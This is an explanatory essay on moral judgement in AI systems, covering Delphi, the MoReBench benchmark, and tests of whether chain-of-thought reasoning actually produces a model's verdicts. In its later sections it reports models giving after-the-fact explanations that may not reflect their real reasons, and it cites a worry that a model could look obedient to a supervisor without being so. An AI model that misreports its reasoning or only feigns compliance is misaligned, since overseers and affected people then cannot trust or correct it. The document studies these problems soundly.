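A carmaker might hope to explain its cars' choices by having the software write down its reasons. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write fluent reasons for a verdict on almost any moral question. People affected by a decision can use them only if the reasons are good, and for some purposes the reasons must also be what produced the verdict.

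### Delphi's verdicts

Delphi, one of the best-known moral programs, gave verdicts and almost no reasons. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put the language model online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act and got a short judgement, and they sent more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by paid online workers. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". Killing a bear to save a child was okay, but killing one to please a child was wrong.

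*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with the workers on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen in training. GPT-4, a much more general model, agreed on 79.5 per cent. These figures measure agreement with a group of mostly white, educated Americans. Delphi judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, for example, although many people there find it offensive.

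Delphi handled many changes of wording well. The team wrote 259 situations with added context, and Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's. But visitors soon found wordings that misled it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and called only $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* notes that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

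The team's example of a mistake people rarely make is Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Delphi had probably learned that a good purpose often excuses an act, as with the bear and the child, but not how much a purpose can excuse. Users could not check this from its verdicts.

Another of the team's tests shows how hard it can be to interpret a verdict without a reason. They asked Delphi about 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. It disagreed with 1.3 per cent of sentences like "poor people have the right to own property", but only 0.2 per cent when the team replaced "have" with "should have". Some of the extra disagreement may not be prejudice, because "have" could describe how the world treats poor people. A stated reason might have shown which meaning the program was responding to.

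Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better accuracy wouldn't fix programs like Delphi, which they called "unsafe at any accuracy". A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox may be close to the truth, and somebody can check it by weighing the ox, but nobody can check an average moral opinion that way, and majorities have supported slavery. People correct moral opinions by arguing about them, and for that they need to know which norms the opinions rest on. Delphi's output didn't include its norms, and none of the workers had agreed to take responsibility for its new verdicts.

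Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting what people think, and they don't endorse every judgement in its training data. Talat and colleagues reply that telling someone an act is wrong is a moral instruction, whatever the builders intended. Their reply is convincing given Delphi's wording. "Most of our American workers would call this wrong" would have been more accurate and easier to dispute.

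The Delphi team later built a version with explicit reasoning. It splits a situation into parts. For example, it splits "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". It collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, along with verdicts from ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then builds a graph linking the verdicts that ought to agree, and finds the answer that best fits these links. A critic can inspect the graph and object to a particular rule or link, which seems to address Talat and colleagues' complaint about hidden norms.

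### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

By 2025 many language models wrote long passages of reasoning, called thinking traces or chains of thought, before they answered. *MoReBench* (2025) introduced a test that grades this reasoning and doesn't require any particular verdict. In about 59 per cent of the test's 1,000 moral scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act by itself.

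The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per scenario. A second expert reviewed each list. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies what matters, sets out its steps clearly, weighs the considerations against one another, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential.

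The score is in effect the share of the total weight that the reasoning earns by meeting the good criteria and avoiding the bad ones. For example, if a scenario had three criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3, reasoning that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 3 + 3 = 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent.

Another language model does the marking. Its marks agreed with an expert's slightly more closely than a second expert's did, which eases the concern that the method is circular.

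*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a summary for the company Scale AI, describes a scenario in which students rely so much on an AI chess tutor that they are no longer learning to think, but less help might hurt them in a coming tournament. GPT-5 mini noted this conflict and based its proposal on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning and then dropped the point. This weakness was common among the models, which met more than 80 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations.

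These are some of the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 69.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70.3 | 75.4 |
| Average of 14 models | 55.0 | 72.3 |

Gemini's low trace score may not mean that it reasoned badly. Companies with closed models usually publish a summary of the trace, and the summary may leave out steps that would have earned marks. Handoko and colleagues also worry that a summary can make confused reasoning look orderly.

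Neither size nor mathematical ability predicted the scores well. GPT-5 mini scored higher than the full GPT-5, perhaps because smaller models have to write out steps that larger ones can take without writing them down. The correlations between trace scores and four well-known tests, including one of mathematics and one of programming, ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 14 models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

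The researchers also report a length-corrected score, which multiplies the original score by 1,000 and divides it by the number of characters. This penalises length so heavily that a perfect trace of 4,000 characters would get 25, while a mediocre one of 1,000 characters could get 40. Someone who wants to challenge a decision would usually prefer the perfect trace. Larger models mostly do better on the length-corrected score.

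### Newer models and a disputed marking scheme

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, scored the final answers of newer models and found little change. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6 and GPT-5.4 70.2, all below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.1 in the same comparison. Even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, got 69.7.

Zhu and Lazar blame the marking scheme. When they asked models to write criteria for 100 of the scenarios, as the experts had done, the three leading models they tried covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' criteria. Four small models covered 81 to 86 per cent, although their own answers had scored below 60. So the models seem able to identify what matters even when their answers leave some of it out.

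Forty-four per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

This second result is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being scored. More general criteria are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B rose to 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9, so the new scheme barely distinguishes a tiny model from a leading one. Zhu and Lazar are more convincing when they say that, without human scores for comparison, nobody can tell whether 60 per cent is better or worse than a person would do. The closest available comparison is a check in which experts wrote careful reasoning for 30 of the scenarios. Their reasoning scored about 0.53, and if that means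 53 on the models' scale, most models' final answers scored higher.

In the same check, other experts argued for the opposite action in each scenario, and their reasoning scored 0.55. This is by design, since the benchmark accepts more than one conclusion. But it means the person affected can't tell from a high score whether the verdict was right, let alone whether the reasoning led to it.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

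In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that models give before deciding with the reasons they give afterwards. They gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must choose whom to save. They asked the models to reason and then decide in one version of the prompt, and to decide and then explain in the other. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about consequences, such as saving more lives, and eight about duties, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable.

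| Order | Reasons about consequences | Reasons about duties | Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 53% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Decide, then explain | 62% | 38% | 0.64 |

The percentages follow from the average gap that Samway and colleagues report between the two kinds of reason. The researchers describe reasoning before the decision as leaning towards duty, but on average it was split almost evenly between the two kinds.

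Models that explained their decisions afterwards cited consequences more than models that reasoned first, but they saved the larger group less often. This doesn't show that the models decide from duty and then justify the decision by calculating consequences, much as people confabulate. The two orders often led to different decisions, so the models may have been explaining different choices.

Comparing models gives better evidence. How often a model saved the larger group was more closely related to the kinds of reasons it gave before deciding than to the kinds it gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, but accept that they can't establish cause. The lean towards duty also seems to depend on training, since in five of six pairs, a model trained to reason at length cited consequences more than a similar ordinary model did.

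Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its verdict by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes. *MoReBench* did this with three models in 30 scenarios, recording each model's choice and then replacing its thinking trace with an expert's argument for the opposite action. The models switched in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, they switched in only 1 to 10 per cent, so the argument's direction mattered much more than the change of author.

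This is good evidence that the text in a trace can affect a moral verdict, but weaker evidence that a model's own trace explains its verdict. A model might settle on an answer immediately, write reasons to fit it, and still follow different reasons when someone substitutes them. People did something similar in the Swedish experiment when they defended opinions that a trick had attributed to them. In the 8 to 19 per cent of cases where the model didn't switch, a reader would have seen an argument for one action followed by a choice of the other.

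Several newer methods try to close this gap. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it passes two tests. First, the reasoning and the answer must take the same side, both before and after researchers insert a contrary argument. Second, the inserted argument must change the side taken by either the reasoning that follows it or the answer. A model that writes "so the car should brake" and then chooses to swerve fails the first test, even if each part looks sensible.

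*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a rule connects the intermediate step to the decision, such as marking a student's answer from a checklist. Researchers change an item so that the checklist implies a different mark, then check whether the model changes its mark to match. They also correct checklists that the model got wrong. The same method would work for a loan program that first lists whether an applicant has a steady income and unpaid bills. If changing "unpaid bills" from yes to no never affects the decision, the list does not show how the program decides.

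Other researchers alter the network's internal numbers instead of its text. Damaging a network can change its answer for many reasons, so a changed answer alone proves little. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore works out in advance which answer each altered step should lead to, and counts a success only if the model gives that answer. It also runs a text-based test on the same items to measure how much the two tests disagree.

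### Advice that readers find convincing

Readers can find a model's reasons impressive without any of these tests. Zhu and Lazar report a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which readers rated a language model's moral advice against a newspaper ethicist's. The study found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

Such ratings matter because they suggest that people will take the advice, but they don't show that the advice is right. Experts wrote equally good arguments for opposite actions in the MoReBench scenarios, and a fluent model could presumably do the same. A useful follow-up would be to ask one model to argue for each side of a dilemma and have different readers rate each answer. If both answers got high ratings, the ratings would mostly measure how well the model writes.

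When a model gives advice, it may not matter much whether its stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her brother that his business plan is hopeless, and the reply mentions that he is about to borrow against his house. She can check that this is true and decide how much it matters, however the model arrived at its answer. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no chance to weigh the reason for the swerve before it happened. Her family can judge whether the stated reason would have justified the swerve, but they also want to know whether it was the actual reason, and a persuasive explanation can't establish that.

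### Driving models that write a reason for each manoeuvre

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo writes a reason along with the path it plans. This would seem to give the parents in Santa Monica the record they lacked of why the car was going at that speed. The record's value depends on how closely the written reason is connected to the driving.

The simplest measure is whether the model's sentence agrees with its planned path. A program can translate the path into words such as "slows" or "moves left" and check them against the sentence. If the sentence is "slow down because a child may step out from the queue" and the planned speed drops from 17 to 12 mph, they agree. But they would also agree if the model had planned the path first and then described it, or if it had slowed for a brake light ahead. A high rate of agreement usefully rules out sentences that contradict the driving, but it doesn't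 show that the stated reasons caused the driving.

Engineers could run two further tests. They could change the sentence to "keep going because the road is clear" and see whether the path changes, which would show whether the driving depends on the sentence. They could also delete only the queue from a simulated scene. If the car still slows down, the queue was probably not the reason. A model could pass either test and fail the other. For example, its path might change with the sentence even though the queue had no effect on what the sentence said.

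*Why2Speak* (2026) describes similar tests for programs that must decide whether to intervene or hold back. Researchers let the model finish its reasoning, cut the reasoning short, or replace it with neutral filler. If filler works as well as real reasoning, the content of the reasoning isn't contributing to the decision. They also train small programs called probes to predict the decision from the network's internal numbers, which can show whether the model had decided before it finished writing. Finally, they compare the type of intervention the probes detect with the type the model states.

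The researchers also tried rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning. In training, its reward is

r = 1 × (1 + 0.3 × dep) if the decision is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where dep shows whether finishing the reasoning changes the decision, compared with cutting it short. If dep is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't, a correct decision earns 1.3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

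This reward gives the model an incentive to use what it writes, but in a car it could favor late decisions. If a child is plainly in the road, a good model should choose to brake from the first word, and it would earn only 1. A model that would have kept driving if interrupted, and chose to brake only at the end of its paragraph, would earn 1.3. Designers who used this reward for driving would need to make an exception for emergencies, where a quick decision is better than one that depends on written reasoning.

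### Agents built to act on reasons

Designers can build a system that has to use reasons, instead of testing afterwards whether reasons mattered. Dargasz (2025) does this in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, for a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot bumps into people, they may fall off the bridge, and anyone who falls into the water drowns unless the robot rescues them.

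The robot learns to deliver packages by trial and error, as many such agents do. What is new is a separate module that works with explicit rules:

1. If someone is in the water, there is a reason to rescue them.
2. If someone is on the bridge, there is a reason not to push them off.
3. If the robot can't do both, a ranking determines which duty takes priority.

The robot starts without these rules. If it ignores a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the module adds the first rule. The judge, which could be a group of people affected by the system, can teach it the ranking in the same way. Other parts of the program then carry out the duties. One blocks any move that would push someone off the bridge, and another has learned how to perform a rescue.

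The explanation "it turned back because someone was in the water" is faithful to the module's reasoning, because the module derived the duty from that fact. The explanation is less informative about how the robot recognises a person in the water. In a real car, a trained network would probably handle this recognition, and it might mistake a floating coat for a swimmer.

Stated rules are also easy to dispute. Dargasz suggests that a robot which ranks rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, since the robot has endangered someone who was safe. The German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people also counts against the push. Critics can find the ranking, object to it and ask the judge to reverse it, without having to guess why the robot acted as it did.

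The thesis also discusses a weakness of the method, that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. The three rules above don't distinguish a rescue that will almost certainly succeed from one that is nearly hopeless. A driving program has to make such distinctions constantly, which is why the Munich planner multiplies harm by probability. Designers could add probabilities to the rules, but they would then have to defend weights as well as rankings.

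### The case against full transparency

In *Black Box Deployed*, Matthew Brophy (2025) argues that demanding full transparency of large language models is misguided because they have no mind in which we could find their reasons, only a calculation spread over billions of numbers. He proposes ten criteria that mostly concern behaviour, such as whether the system acts acceptably, responds to context, and improves when people correct it. He applies them to an imaginary driverless public bus in which ChatGPT-4o makes the decisions.

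One of the criteria is "partial transparency", which means the system should give people useful insight into its decisions, for instance by showing its chain of thought, even if most of the calculation stays hidden. Brophy accepts that the explanation may not be the real cause of the decision. He calls it a "sound confabulation" if it is still a coherent and ethically well-reasoned case for the decision. He points out that people also often find their reasons afterwards, and we still let them make important decisions.

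He also doubts that a rule-based supervisor could control a capable language model, because the model might learn to look obedient without being so. This is a fair concern about attaching a module like Dargasz's to a chatbot, but it applies less to her robot, whose module directs the parts that carry out its duties.

Brophy's position is reasonable for deciding whether to put a system into service. A bus that has an excellent record but works in ways we can't know may well be better than a worse bus that can explain its decisions. And if a bus has to justify its choices, a sound argument is more useful to the public than the billions of numbers behind them.

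But he also expects these explanations to help engineers find faults, which he calls "moral bugs". An explanation that doesn't report the real cause of a decision can mislead them. Suppose the bus brakes hard for a plastic bag and a standing passenger breaks her wrist. The bus explains that it mistook the bag for a small child, and that a bruised passenger is better than a dead child. This is a sound justification. But if the real cause was glare on a camera, engineers who believe the explanation will spend months training the bus to recognise bags, and glare will still make it brake.
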